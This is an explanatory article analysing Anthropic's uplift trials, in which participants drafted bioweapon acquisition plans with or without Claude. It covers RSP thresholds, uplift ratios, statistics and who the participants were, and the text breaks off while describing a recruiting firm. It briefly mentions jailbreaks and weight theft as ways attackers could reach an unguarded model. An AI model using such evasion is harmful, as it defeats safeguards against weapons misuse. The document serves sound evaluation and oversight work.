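# Who took part in Anthropic's bioweapons acquisition uplift trials for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4

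## What the trials measured and what they were for

In 2025 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI language models, published two rounds of experiments in which people drafted a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some participants had only the internet, and others also had Claude. The first round tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the second tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic introduced together in May 2025. Anthropic compared the plans to estimate how much a model adds to what a person could do without it, and used the estimate in deciding how strong each model's safeguards should be.

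Researchers call an experiment of this kind an uplift trial or a human uplift study. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, adopts a definition from earlier work, under which such a study measures how much people's performance on a task changes when they have access to a general-purpose model, compared with the tools they already have, such as internet search. However, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting uses of "uplift" among leading AI organisations and describes Anthropic's use as lacking a methodological definition. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) notes that the results of weapons-risk studies are hard to compare because the studies differ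 in whom they count as a non-expert, what they compare the model with, and what rule they use to turn a result into a decision.

Few developers were running such trials. Anthropic is the only company with an entry in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven AI companies. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, mention older trials with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3, but found no company other than Anthropic that claimed to have run one with its current models.

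### The policy behind the trials

Anthropic ran the trials under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a public commitment, first made in September 2023, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines a capability threshold as a level of ability, fixed in advance, that signals a need for stronger safeguards. The relevant threshold, CBRN-3, describes a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic must comprehensively test any model that is notably more capable than the last one it comprehensively tested. If the company can show that the model is sufficiently far below the threshold, the model stays under AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), the default protections.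 Otherwise, Anthropic has promised to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" and move up to AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

The burden of proof is therefore on the claim that a model is safe, so a model can be placed under ASL-3 without anyone having shown that it is dangerous. Anthropic said in a footnote that it expected this might be the case for a substantial period. In October 2024, before it published either round, the company also stopped relying on prespecified tests and began requiring an affirmative case drawn from all the evidence. No single trial result triggers ASL-3 automatically. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer weigh the trial alongside expert red-teaming (in which specialists probe the model for dangerous help), automated virology tasks and question sets.

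The decision to move to ASL-3 matters because the move takes substantial work. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs for help with extended weapons work, and more than 100 security controls around the model's weights. The weights are the model's numerical parameters, and a thief who obtained them could run the model without its protections.

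Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, its published report on the models' testing, distinguishes rule-out evaluations from rule-in evaluations. A rule-out evaluation can establish that a model falls below a threshold. If the model misses certain performance targets, Anthropic concludes with confidence that it lacks the capability of concern. A rule-in evaluation, which can establish that a model has crossed the threshold, sets a higher bar. It requires consistent and reliable performance and typically involves a human uplift trial.

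The bioweapons trial falls on both sides of this division. Anthropic named uplift trials as typical of rule-in work, but it set both a lower and an upper threshold for this one, and it used the lower threshold when deciding whether it could rule out ASL-3.

### Two days, a plan and a rubric

Both rounds had the same basic format. Participants had up to two days to write a comprehensive acquisition plan; the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* puts the working time at 12 hours across those two days. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the model-assisted group also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Participants could use any software they liked, but Anthropic gave them no guidance on how to use it. For the second round, Anthropic reported groups of 8 to 10 people and allowed the use of Claude's Research tools and extended thinking mode, in which the model reasons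 at length before it answers.

Participants produced written plans and did no laboratory work. The professional services firm Deloitte gave each plan a percentage score, using a detailed rubric that covered the key steps of the acquisition pathway. Anthropic also reported critical failures, meaning errors that would make a plan fail in the real world. Anthropic has not published the rubric, and Deloitte revised it between the rounds, so scores from different rounds may not be directly comparable.

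Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) helps explain this design. It argues that a model's quiz scores reveal too little about its usefulness to an attacker, and that a proper test needs real people and a comparison with the most accessible alternative, the internet. Anthropic removed the safeguards to see the model's maximum capability. Under the RSP, it must also assume that attackers might jailbreak a model (trick it past its safeguards) or steal its weights, and testing a model that refuses to answer would not show what such attackers could get out of it.

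Anthropic called both rounds controlled trials, but did not report whether it assigned people to groups at random or whether the graders knew which group had written each plan. With groups of about ten, a few unusually well-prepared people in one group could noticeably shift its average.

The trials' control groups also differ slightly from the baseline in Anthropic's RSP. Under the RSP, Anthropic measures a model's help against what people could achieve with the online resources of 2023, a comparison it conceded is hard to make in practice. A control group in a later trial can also use material published since then. Any improvement in online material since 2023 would therefore raise the group's score and make the model look less helpful than it would against the 2023 baseline.

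Participants did not always work with the model that Anthropic later released. Anthropic did not repeat the trial on the final version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but checked that its automated test results fell within the range of the earlier versions' results.

### From scores to a ratio

The uplift ratio, which Anthropic also called total uplift, is the mean score of the model-assisted group divided by the mean score of the control group:

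uplift ratio = mean score with Claude ÷ mean score without Claude

Suppose the control group averages 20% and the assisted group 50%. The ratio is 50 ÷ 20, or 2.5×. Raw uplift, on the most natural reading, is the difference between the two means, here 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30.

Anthropic used the term "raw uplift" for the second round without defining it. Ho and Berg prefer the plain difference but also consider dividing the difference by the assisted group's score, which would give 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60 in the same example. Anthropic's figures lend some support to the second formula, because under it a ratio of 5× always gives 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, the figure Anthropic paired with 5×. The plain difference gives 0.8 at a ratio of 5× only if the control group scores 20% and the assisted group scores 100%.

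### Anthropic's decision lines

In both rounds, Anthropic treated a ratio of at least 5× as significant additional risk and a ratio of at most 2.8× as acceptable risk. It did not say how to interpret results in between. Before the Claude 3.7 Sonnet trial, it also pre-registered two thresholds based only on the assisted group's performance. For the second round, it left these thresholds out of its account of the trial and added raw uplift of at least 0.8 as an alternative to the 5× threshold.

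| Measure | Line | Anthropic's interpretation | Round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift ratio | 5× or more | Significant additional risk | Both |
| Uplift ratio | 2.8× or less | Acceptable risk | Both |
| Raw uplift | 0.8 or more | Significant additional risk | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
| Assisted group's mean score | 80% | Indicates ASL-3 capabilities | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Assisted group's mean score | Below 50% | Several key steps were wrong | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |

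The 5× and 2.8× thresholds came from an analysis of threats. Anthropic framed them in terms of a "real-world" uplift trial but applied them to a text-based one. It acknowledged that a written plan is a much weaker proxy, since a real attempt also depends on hands-on skill, access to materials and equipment, and persistence. It called the choice conservative, apparently reasoning that Claude helps more with writing a plan than with carrying one out. If so, 2.8× uplift in the text-based trial corresponds to less uplift in a real attempt, and Anthropic would become concerned before real-world uplift reached 2.8×.

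That is plausible for the lower line, though not guaranteed. An untrained person's chance of producing a weapon may be close to zero, and a rise from 1% to 5% would be a fivefold increase. But on a rubric that gives credit for each step, people with only the internet score a fair number of points, which leaves limited room above them. Ho and Berg noticed that with a control group at 25%, as in the second round, reaching the upper line of 5× would require a score of 125%. Anthropic did not state whether scores stop at 100%. If they do, no model could have reached 5× against that control group, however much it helped, and the limited room also makes it easier to stay under 2.8×.

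Ho and Berg also complained that readers cannot tell where Anthropic's thresholds came from. The complaint is fair, but Anthropic was open to it partly because it published thresholds at all. Ho and Berg found none for individual evaluations from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Anthropic itself was unsure how uplift in an evaluation translates into real-world uplift, and relied on a probabilistic model for its best estimates.

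In Anthropic's one early laboratory comparison, in 2024, eight people carried out basic biology protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including the internet-only group, which the company took as a hint that hands-on skill may be less of a barrier than many suppose. The comparison was too small and its tasks too simple to support much more than that.

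### Why the choice of participants matters

The uplift ratio is the assisted group's mean score divided by the control group's, so it depends on who is in the control group as well as on the model. In the invented trial, the control group scored 20% and the assisted group 50%, a ratio of 2.5×. If the control group were replaced with people who know more biology and score 30% unaided, and the assisted group still averaged 50%, the ratio would drop to about 1.7× even though Claude had not changed. In a real trial both groups would come from the same source, and better-prepared people would probably score higher with Claude too, so the ratio could rise or fall.

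Unlike the ratio, the pre-registered 80% line doesn't depend on how well participants would do without the model, so a more expert assisted group reaches it more easily with the same model. A trial with skilled participants could therefore cross 80% while its ratio stayed well under 2.8×. For example, if the control group scored 45% and the assisted group scored 85%, the ratio would be 1.9×.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* treats any single study's finding as information about one combination of people, task and model. Anthropic wanted to draw a conclusion about the people CBRN-3 describes. A ratio below 2.8× is evidence about them only to the extent that the participants had similar prior knowledge and a similar ability to use the model's help.

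## Whom the ASL-3 threshold describes

The threshold actor is the kind of person or group that a capability threshold is about. Anthropic describes this actor for CBRN-3 in both the main text of the RSP and an appendix. In the main text of version 2.2, which was in force when the company released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set the threshold at a model that can "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds", acting alone or in groups, to make or acquire a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and to use it. It illustrates such a background with the words "e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees".

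The appendix entry is worded differently and gives more detail. It describes an actor with a basic STEM background whom the model helps with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" a weapon. Anthropic assumes that the attackers have funding, up to a year and full access to the model, but "no initial specialized expertise". It presents the main text as a summary of the appendix, so the appendix is probably the better guide where the two differ. If the policy is unintentionally ambiguous, the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive decides what it means, and Anthropic aims to clarify it in the next version.

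Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's account of the safeguards it introduced with Claude Opus 4, uses both wordings. Its body follows the policy's main text, while a footnote repeats the appendix sentence word for word, including the phrase "basic STEM backgrounds".

### Individuals or groups

CBRN-3 covers both individuals and groups. Anthropic sets no limit on the size of a group and does not say whether every member must have only a basic background. Because the attackers start without specialized expertise, a group that includes a trained virologist probably falls outside the threshold. Five graduates in different subjects seem to fall inside it, although together they would know much more than any one of them. A later version of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), recommends safeguards for this threshold against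 misuse by "individual users and relatively small teams", but it also gives no number.

The trials seem to have tested only individuals. In its account of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet trial, Anthropic attributes plans and scores to single participants and mentions no teamwork. A group of graduates would probably write a better plan than one graduate, with or without Claude, so the results are weaker evidence about groups than about individuals.

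Anthropic is concerned about this actor because so many people fit the description. It justified the ASL-3 safeguards by arguing that a model past CBRN-3 could greatly increase the number of actors able to cause this sort of damage. In a May 2025 changelog note, still included in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company added that its CBRN-3 scenarios involve large numbers of users with access to an unguarded model. It thought they would more likely get that access through a universal jailbreak (one that works reliably) than through theft of the weights.

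This reasoning could apply to the average STEM graduate or to the most able and persistent graduate in a very large population. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet card is closer to the second reading, since Anthropic describes its main concern there as "determined actors". The difference matters for a trial because a group of ten average graduates might well include nobody from the best twentieth of STEM graduates. A model that helped only that twentieth could still sharply increase the number of capable attackers.

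### Basic technical backgrounds

The undergraduate STEM degree is an example, as "e.g." indicates. A laboratory technician or a self-taught engineer without a degree could also have a basic technical background. Anthropic does not specify a minimum background or a field of study. On an ordinary reading, mathematics and microbiology degrees are both STEM degrees, although a microbiologist would start a bioweapons trial with a large advantage over a mathematician.

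The appendix narrows this somewhat, because an attacker with "no initial specialized expertise" might not have a microbiology degree. But Anthropic does not define specialized expertise, which may or may not include an undergraduate degree. A general definition is hard to give because CBRN-3 covers four kinds of weapon, and a nuclear engineering graduate can be a beginner in biology without being one in radiological or nuclear matters. Whether a background is basic therefore depends on the weapon, and the trials dealt with biological weapons.

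Anthropic came closest to grading backgrounds explicitly in a different test. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic used 33 expert-written questions about biological weapons, which the model answered by itself. External experts marked the answers by hand and compared them with answers that three groups of people had given in the summer of 2024:

| Group | Background |
|---|---|
| Novices | STEM degrees |
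| Intermediates | Domain-specific degrees |
| Experts | Domain-specific PhDs |

In this test the model stood in for an "uplifted novice", a novice with the model's help. Anthropic set the test's threshold at matching or beating the experts on at least 27 of the 33 questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat them on 17, or about 52%, and Anthropic warned that hand marking made the results somewhat variable. The method assumes that a novice would know which questions to ask and could use the answers. An uplift trial does not rely on that assumption, because the participants have to do both themselves.

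The novices in this grading have almost the same description as the CBRN-3 actor. Anthropic seems to have meant that most of the novices had degrees in other subjects, since otherwise the distinction between novices and intermediates would not make sense. On that reading, someone with a relevant biology degree is already a step above the threshold actor. This is an inference, because Anthropic did not say how wide a "domain" is or that the grading applied to the uplift trials. It did write that models gave some uplift to "novices" in one uplift study, but it did not define the word there.

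Of three imaginary applicants for a trial, only a software developer with a computer science degree clearly fits every version of the threshold's wording. A biology graduate who works in a hospital laboratory fits the main text, but may fail the appendix's test of specialized expertise and would probably count as an intermediate in the 33-question grading. A physicist with a doctorate has no expertise in biology, but is used to reading research papers and planning long projects, which is more than a basic technical background.

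Anthropic leaves laboratory experience out of the definition, and was unsure how much it matters. In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, the company reported that the experts it surveyed generally agreed on the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people acquire by doing a task, though some thought that others overstated this barrier. If tacit knowledge is important, a graduate with two years of laboratory experience is a much more capable attacker than one with the same degree and no experience, and a written trial would show only part of that difference.

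### Money, time and skill with AI

The appendix to version 2.2 describes attackers who have up to one year and an unspecified amount of funding. A year of full-time work is roughly 2,000 hours. Participants in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet trial had 12 hours, about 0.6% of that.

Because the threshold gives attackers a year, they lack specialized expertise only at the start. A capable engineering graduate who studied biology full time for six months would no longer be a beginner, so a participant who already knows some biology could reasonably stand in for the attacker halfway through the year. This is the best argument for recruiting people with more than a STEM degree. However, an attacker might learn biology faster with Claude's help than from textbooks alone, and a trial that starts with trained people cannot measure that part of Claude's contribution.

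Anthropic does not specify in the definition how well the attackers can use AI, but its testing rules partly address this. Under version 2.2, Anthropic must consider how much better a model performs with resources that a realistic attacker would have, including fine-tuning (further training of the model), scaffolding (software that lets the model use tools and work in steps) and expert prompting. When Anthropic estimates how much a model might improve after testing, it counts techniques that a moderately resourced group could use without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. The attacker Anthropic plans for is thus a beginner in weapons science who may be skilled at using AI models. A trial whose participants rarely use such models would tend to underestimate how much Claude could help this attacker.

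### How much help, and with what

Anthropic gives no number for "significantly". In a footnote to version 2.2, it says it is uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. Instead, it keeps a list of specific weapons-related capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards. The company treats the list as sensitive and planned to share it with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The 5× and 2.8× cutoffs come from the system cards and apply only to the trial.

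Whether help is significant also depends on who receives it. An explanation of a standard laboratory method could save a computer scientist weeks of study but be no help to a microbiologist who already knows it.

A smaller difficulty is that Anthropic does not say whether the 2023 baseline includes chatbots, which were already in public use that year. A control group with an early chatbot would probably score a little higher than one with search engines alone. For a different threshold in version 3.4, Anthropic does specify a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

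The two wordings of CBRN-3 differ most on the stages of an attack. The main text joins the stages with "and", so a model would have to help people both get a weapon and use it. The appendix joins them with "or", so significant help with a single stage is enough. Participants in the trials were asked for an acquisition plan, which falls under obtaining or producing a weapon. Under the appendix wording, strong uplift on that task would bear directly on whether the model had crossed the threshold. Under the main text, Anthropic would also need evidence about whether the model helps people use a weapon.

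The trials also covered fewer kinds of weapon than the threshold does. Anthropic concentrated on biological risks with the largest consequences, such as pandemics. It ran no specific chemical evaluations for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration for radiological and nuclear testing. However well chosen, the participants could represent the CBRN-3 actor only for biological weapons, one of the four kinds in the threshold.

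### The wording from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic introduced separate capability thresholds in version 2.0 of the RSP, in October 2024. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, which the company wrote while that version was in force, describes an actor with a basic technical background and gives an undergraduate STEM degree as an example. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) contains the same description, along with the appendix entry that version 2.2 repeats. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) called the changes in version 2.1 minor, and its only change in version 2.2 concerned which insiders the security safeguards must guard against. Both trials therefore took place under the same definition of the actor.

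Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 but kept this description. Version 3.0 renames the threshold "non-novel chemical/biological weapons production" and no longer includes radiological and nuclear weapons in it. The weapon must also have serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) and version 3.4 of July 2026 have the same text, and Anthropic's changelog lists no change to this threshold in the versions between them.

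| Version | In force from | Actor in the ASL-3 weapons threshold | Actor in the higher weapons threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | No separate capability threshold | No separate capability threshold |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds | None |
| 2.1 and 2.2 | March and May 2025 | Same | Moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams |
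| 3.0 to 3.2 | February to April 2026 | Same | Threat actors such as moderately resourced, expert-backed teams |
| 3.3 and 3.4 | May and July 2026 | Same | Well-resourced teams, for example with recent PhDs |

When Anthropic rewrote the policy, it dropped the appendix of detailed thresholds, which had described an actor with a year of time, funding and no initial expertise. It also removed the "or" between the stages of an attack, so the current text has only "create/obtain and deploy". The policy now describes the actor in less detail than the version that applied to the trials, though in version 3.0 Anthropic committed to specifying the threats it considers in periodic Risk Reports.

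### The actor above the threshold

Anthropic added the CBRN-4 threshold in version 2.1, after the Claude 3.7 Sonnet trial and before the release of Claude Opus 4. This threshold describes a moderately resourced state programme with relevant experts. In the appendix, Anthropic specified that a model would reach CBRN-4 if it could raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

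This definition is more precise than the one for CBRN-3 because it specifies a field, a level of training and a level of performance that the team must reach. In version 3.4, Anthropic gave more detail, describing a team with, for example, millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading programmes. It asked whether a model could replace a world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit, and estimated that there are hundreds of such specialists.

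A biologist with a new PhD clearly belongs to CBRN-4, which helps to mark the upper limit of CBRN-3. Master's students in microbiology, experienced laboratory technicians and biology graduates with a few years in industry have more expertise than the CBRN-3 actor and less than the CBRN-4 team, but Anthropic doesn't name them in either threshold. They are also easier to recruit for a biology task than complete beginners, who may have little reason to volunteer.

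### From the wording to recruitment criteria

An organiser recruiting for CBRN-3 would have to turn its wording into criteria that an applicant can meet or fail. The table below does this for the version 2.2 text, which applied to Claude Opus 4. The strict reading stays as close as possible to the attacker described in the appendix and in Anthropic's testing rules. The loose reading allows people and trial conditions that the wording does not clearly exclude, or that an organiser might accept for practical reasons. Some rows cover trial conditions because the definition includes time and money as well as education.

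The last column shows how the control group's average would probably change if the organiser moved from the strict reading to the loose one. These effects are inferences. Some would raise the average and others would lower it, so a two-day trial of biology graduates could have the same control score as a much longer trial of computer scientists.

| Attribute | Strict reading | Loose reading | Likely effect of the loose reading on the control score |
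|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of degree | STEM degree outside the life sciences | Any STEM degree, including biology | Higher, perhaps by more than any other change in education |
| Level of education | Bachelor's degree | Technical training without a degree, or a doctorate in an unrelated field | Lower without a degree, higher with a doctorate |
| Laboratory experience | None beyond undergraduate classes | Some research or paid laboratory work | Slightly higher on a written plan |
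| Knowledge of biological weapons | None | General knowledge from work or private reading | Higher |
| Working arrangement | Individuals and small groups, tested separately | Individuals only | Lower than a group would score |
| Time | Several months, up to a year | Hours or days | Lower |
| Money | A budget for paid sources and services | Free sources only | Slightly lower, or no change |
| Motivation | A strong incentive to produce a good plan | Willingness to take part | Lower |
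| Skill with AI models | Practised at getting detailed help from them | Occasional use | None, because the control group has no model; the assisted group would probably score lower |

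## Who took part, and what they scored

Anthropic published where its participants came from and what they scored, but almost nothing about their education or experience. The only sources for comparing the participants with the recruitment criteria above are two short passages, one in each system card, and the recruiting firms' descriptions of themselves.

The table gives the average scores Anthropic reported, listed by month of publication. Anthropic did not date the trials themselves. The May ratios are the ones Anthropic published. The two February ratios were calculated by dividing the published means, because Anthropic reported only a combined figure of about 2.1× for that round.

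| Participants | Model | Without Claude | With Claude | Difference | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepal AI recruits, February 2025 | Variant of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24% ± 9% | 50% ± 21% | 26 points | 2.08× |
| Anthropic employees, February 2025 | Variant of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27% ± 9% | 57% ± 20% | 30 points | 2.11× |
| Sepal AI and Mercor contractors, May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 25% ± 13% | 63% ± 13% | 38 points | 2.53× |
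| Sepal AI and Mercor contractors, May 2025 | Early version of Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% ± 13% | 42% ± 11% | 17 points | 1.70× |

### Employees and Sepal AI recruits, February 2025

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic drew some participants from its own staff and others from Sepal AI, a company that supplies AI developers with experts and data. Anthropic described the study as "two controlled trials" in one place and "multiple trials" in another. It probably ran one trial for each group, since it reported a control score and an assisted score for both. It did not say how many people were in either group or what jobs the employees did.

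The two pools scored similarly. Employees averaged 3 points more than the Sepal AI recruits without Claude and 7 points more with it. Individual scores seem to have varied widely, so these gaps could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic summed up the round as a "within-group" uplift of about 2.1×. It seems to have compared each assisted group with the control group from the same pool. The two pools' ratios are 2.08 and 2.11, so any reasonable average of them is about 2.1×. Comparing across pools gives different ratios. The employees' score with Claude was 2.4× the Sepal AI recruits' score without it, while the recruits' score with Claude was 1.9× the employees' score without it. A trial whose assisted and control groups drew on the two pools in different proportions could therefore produce a noticeably different ratio for the same model.

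One employee scored 91%. Anthropic did not state which group this person was in, but the control group averaged only 27% ± 9%, so the employee almost certainly had Claude. How much this score raised the average depends on the unreported group size. In a group of ten, the other nine would have averaged about 53%, and the employees' ratio without the top scorer would be just under 2.0×. In a group of five, the other four would have averaged 48.5%, for a ratio of 1.8×.

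Anthropic reported that no participant in either group produced a convincing plan free of critical failures, so even the plan from the employee who scored 91% must have fallen short. A plan could score highly on Deloitte's rubric by getting most of the graded steps right, yet still fail because of a single error elsewhere.

The assisted participants may not all have used the same model. Anthropic tested six snapshots (versions saved during training) of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It described the trials as covering "various model snapshots", but elsewhere in the card it referred to a single earlier snapshot used in the trials. Two of the six were "helpful-only" previews, trained to assist without refusing. These two are the most likely to have been used, because participants had a version without safeguards. If people in one group did use different versions, some of the variation in their scores came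 from the model rather than their own ability.

Anthropic also charted the results against those for an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), and described the two sets of results as comparable. It did not say who used the older model or whether they came from the same two pools. The chart implies that at least one more group took part, or that the same participants did a second task, but nothing else about them is public.

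### Contractors from two firms, May 2025

For the Claude 4 models, Anthropic contracted external participants from Sepal AI and Mercor, an online recruiting company. It did not mention employees this time and gave no reason for the change. Using outsiders avoids one objection to the February round, that people who work at an AI company may be unusually good at getting answers from its model. Anthropic did not say whether any of the Sepal AI contractors had also taken part in February. Someone who had written such a plan before would have an advantage in either group.

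This is the only round for which Anthropic gave group sizes, which were 8 to 10 people. It reported one control group and two assisted groups, one for each model, which makes 24 to 30 participants if nobody served in more than one group. The scores suggest that participants wrote separate plans, since Anthropic gave an average and a spread for the participants in each group and counted the critical failures that participants made. However, its statement that "groups of 8–10 participants" had up to two days to draft a plan could mean that each group wrote one together.

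Both models' ratios use the same control group, whose members averaged 25%, so the two results are not independent checks on each other. If those 8 to 10 people happened to be weaker than the people in the other two groups, both ratios would be too high, or too low if they happened to be stronger.

Anthropic also called the Claude Sonnet 4 result an initial one and said that participants had used an earlier snapshot that was "likely less capable" than the finished model. The released version would probably have given the same people more than 1.70× uplift, and some of the 21-point gap between the Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 groups may reflect the early snapshot. Anthropic planned more analysis and testing but did not expect the results to change its decision about Sonnet 4.

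Participants used the model through Claude.ai, the ordinary chat website, so they did not need to write code or set up software. A contractor with little technical skill could use it much as any subscriber would.

As in February, every participant made at least one critical failure. But Anthropic wrote in a September 2025 article on biological risk that people with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, produced plans with "substantially fewer critical failures" than the control group.

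Unlike in February, Anthropic did not separate the scores by source, so outsiders cannot tell whether Sepal AI and Mercor contractors scored alike, or whether each group had the same mix of the two. If the mix was uneven, the 2.53× uplift includes any difference between the firms' recruits as well as the effect of Claude.

Deloitte revised its rubric between the rounds, so the similar control scores of 24%, 27% and 25% are not evidence that the three pools of participants started with the same ability. The two February scores are easier to compare, assuming the graders used the same version for both pools.

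### The meaning of "±"

Anthropic reported every average with a "±" but did not define the symbol in either account of the trial. In research, the number after it is commonly a standard deviation (how far individual scores typically lie from the average), a standard error (the uncertainty of the average itself), or the half-width of a 95% confidence interval (a wider measure of the same uncertainty).

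The group sizes make the standard error an unlikely reading for the May round. A standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people:

standard error = standard deviation ÷ √n

With 8 to 10 people in the control group, a standard error of 13 points would require a standard deviation of about 37 to 41 points. On a scale from 0 to 100, a group averaging 25% could vary that much only if nearly everyone scored close to 0 or close to 100. Every participant made a critical failure, so it seems unlikely that anyone with only the internet came near 100%.

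The choice between the other two readings affects how precise the results are. A rough calculation, assuming nine people in each group and random assignment, gives these 95% ranges for the Claude Opus 4 ratio:

| If "±" is | Approximate 95% range for the 2.53× ratio |
|---|---|
| A standard deviation | 1.8× to 3.6× |
| The half-width of a 95% confidence interval | 1.6× to 4.1× |

Both ranges lie well above 1×, so there is little doubt that Claude Opus 4 helped these participants. But both also include 2.8×, the highest ratio that Anthropic treated as acceptable. A repeat of the trial with different people from the same sources could quite easily have given a ratio on the other side of 2.8×. For Claude Sonnet 4, the standard deviation reading gives a range of about 1.2× to 2.5×.

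If ±20% is a standard deviation, no similar calculation is possible for February because the group sizes are missing, but the 91% score still sets a minimum group size. With that spread, a group averaging 57% must have at least four people for one of them to score 91%, or five with the formula researchers normally use for small samples.

If the figures are standard deviations, they may also indicate how unevenly people benefited. In February the spread more than doubled with Claude, from 9 points to about 20 in both pools, so some participants apparently gained a lot and others little. In May the spread was 13 points in both the control group and the Opus 4 group, although the average was 38 points higher with the model. Claude Opus 4 may have been easier for a wide range of people to use well, or the May contractors may have been more alike than the February participants. The difference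 between the rounds could also be partly luck, because groups of about ten give only a loose estimate of spread.

### "Novices"

Anthropic called trial participants "novices" in both cards without defining the word for the trials. In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, it wrote that novices had gained some uplift in a study but did not name the study, so "novices" could mean its own employees or only the participants in the Sepal AI trial.

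The May card is clearer about who the novices were. In it, Anthropic compared "novices using Claude Sonnet 4" with the group using Claude Opus 4, so the word must describe the Sepal AI and Mercor contractors. But the card still does not specify what they were new to. A novice could be someone who has never studied biology or a trained biologist who has never worked on dangerous pathogens, and the two would probably get very different scores without Claude.

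Anthropic may have meant people with STEM degrees, as it did when it used the word for the 33 biological-weapons questions, but it did not say that it used the same entry rule for the trials.

Anthropic did not describe the participants' backgrounds in its September 2025 article. It argued that the trials show AI could plausibly give "a non-expert malicious actor" better assistance than the internet does. That argument is strongest if the participants were non-experts, and Anthropic evidently regarded them that way.

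### What Anthropic disclosed

The next table shows what Anthropic stated about each round's participants and procedure. "Not stated" means that the card's account of the trial omits the detail, though Anthropic may still have had a rule or collected the information.

| Item | Claude 3.7 Sonnet card | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 card |
|---|---|---|
| Source of participants | Anthropic employees and Sepal AI | Sepal AI and Mercor |
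| Group sizes | Not stated | 8 to 10 |
| Number from each source | Not stated | Not stated |
| Degrees | Not stated | Not stated |
| Biology training or laboratory experience | Not stated | Not stated |
| Experience with AI models | Not stated | Not stated |
| Screening rules | Not stated | Not stated |
| Pay or rewards for good plans | Not stated | Not stated for the trial |
| Assignment to groups | "Controlled" trials; method not stated | "Controlled" trial; method not stated |
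| Working time | 12 hours over two days | Up to two days; hours not stated |
| Participation in an earlier round | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meaning of "±" | Not stated | Not stated |
| Scores by source | Given for both pools | Not given |
| How Anthropic combined the sources | One figure of about 2.1×; method not stated | One average per group; mix of sources not stated |
| Meaning of "novices" | Not defined for the trials | Not defined for the trial |

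Anthropic improved its reporting between the rounds by adding group sizes, but it stopped separating the scores by source. Neither account gives enough detail to repeat the recruitment, because even someone who hired from the same firms would not know what kind of participants to request.

Anthropic may have had reasons for some of the omissions. It withheld certain thresholds and results in this area as sensitive, and said in both cards that it shares its complete assessment with the partners who test its models before release. Those partners may know much more about the participants. But publishing the number of people with biology degrees in each group seems unlikely to help an attacker.

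The May card addresses pay only in general terms. Anthropic wrote that it works with data-work platforms that share its belief in fair and ethical compensation, and it listed safety evaluation among the tasks their workers do. It did not say whether this applied to the trial's contractors, how much they earned, or whether they earned more for a better plan. A flat fee would give participants little reason to keep working once they had an acceptable draft.

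Anthropic or the recruiting firms probably screened participants for trustworthiness before letting them use a model without safeguards. In its September 2025 article, Anthropic justified removing Claude's safeguards for the trials by saying that it is important to give "trusted parties" access in limited cases. Such screening would not have tested participants' expertise, however, and Anthropic described neither kind of check.

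Outside reviewers had no more information about the participants. In its July 2025 summary of the Opus 4 trial, the Future of Life Institute described them only as contracted from Sepal AI and Mercor.

Anthropic later revised the Opus 4 card but kept the same wording and scores for the trial. The account moved from pages 92–93 to pages 93–94, and readers can cite either edition for the participants. The later edition's changelog lists a new footnote 28, added on 16 July 2025, which links to examples of an unrelated behaviour in which two copies of Claude talking to each other drift into spiritual themes. The other listed changes are minor formatting fixes and, on 2 September, corrected numbers for a coding test.

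### The people Sepal AI and Mercor recruit

Because the system cards give so little detail about the participants, the recruiting firms are the main remaining clue to who they were. Sepal AI started in 2024 and went through the start-up accelerator Y Combinator that summer. The firm described its network in the launch text on its Y Combinator profile, *Sepal AI*, as more than 20,000 experts across STEM and professional services, such as academic PhDs, business analysts, medical professionals, and marketing and finance consultants.

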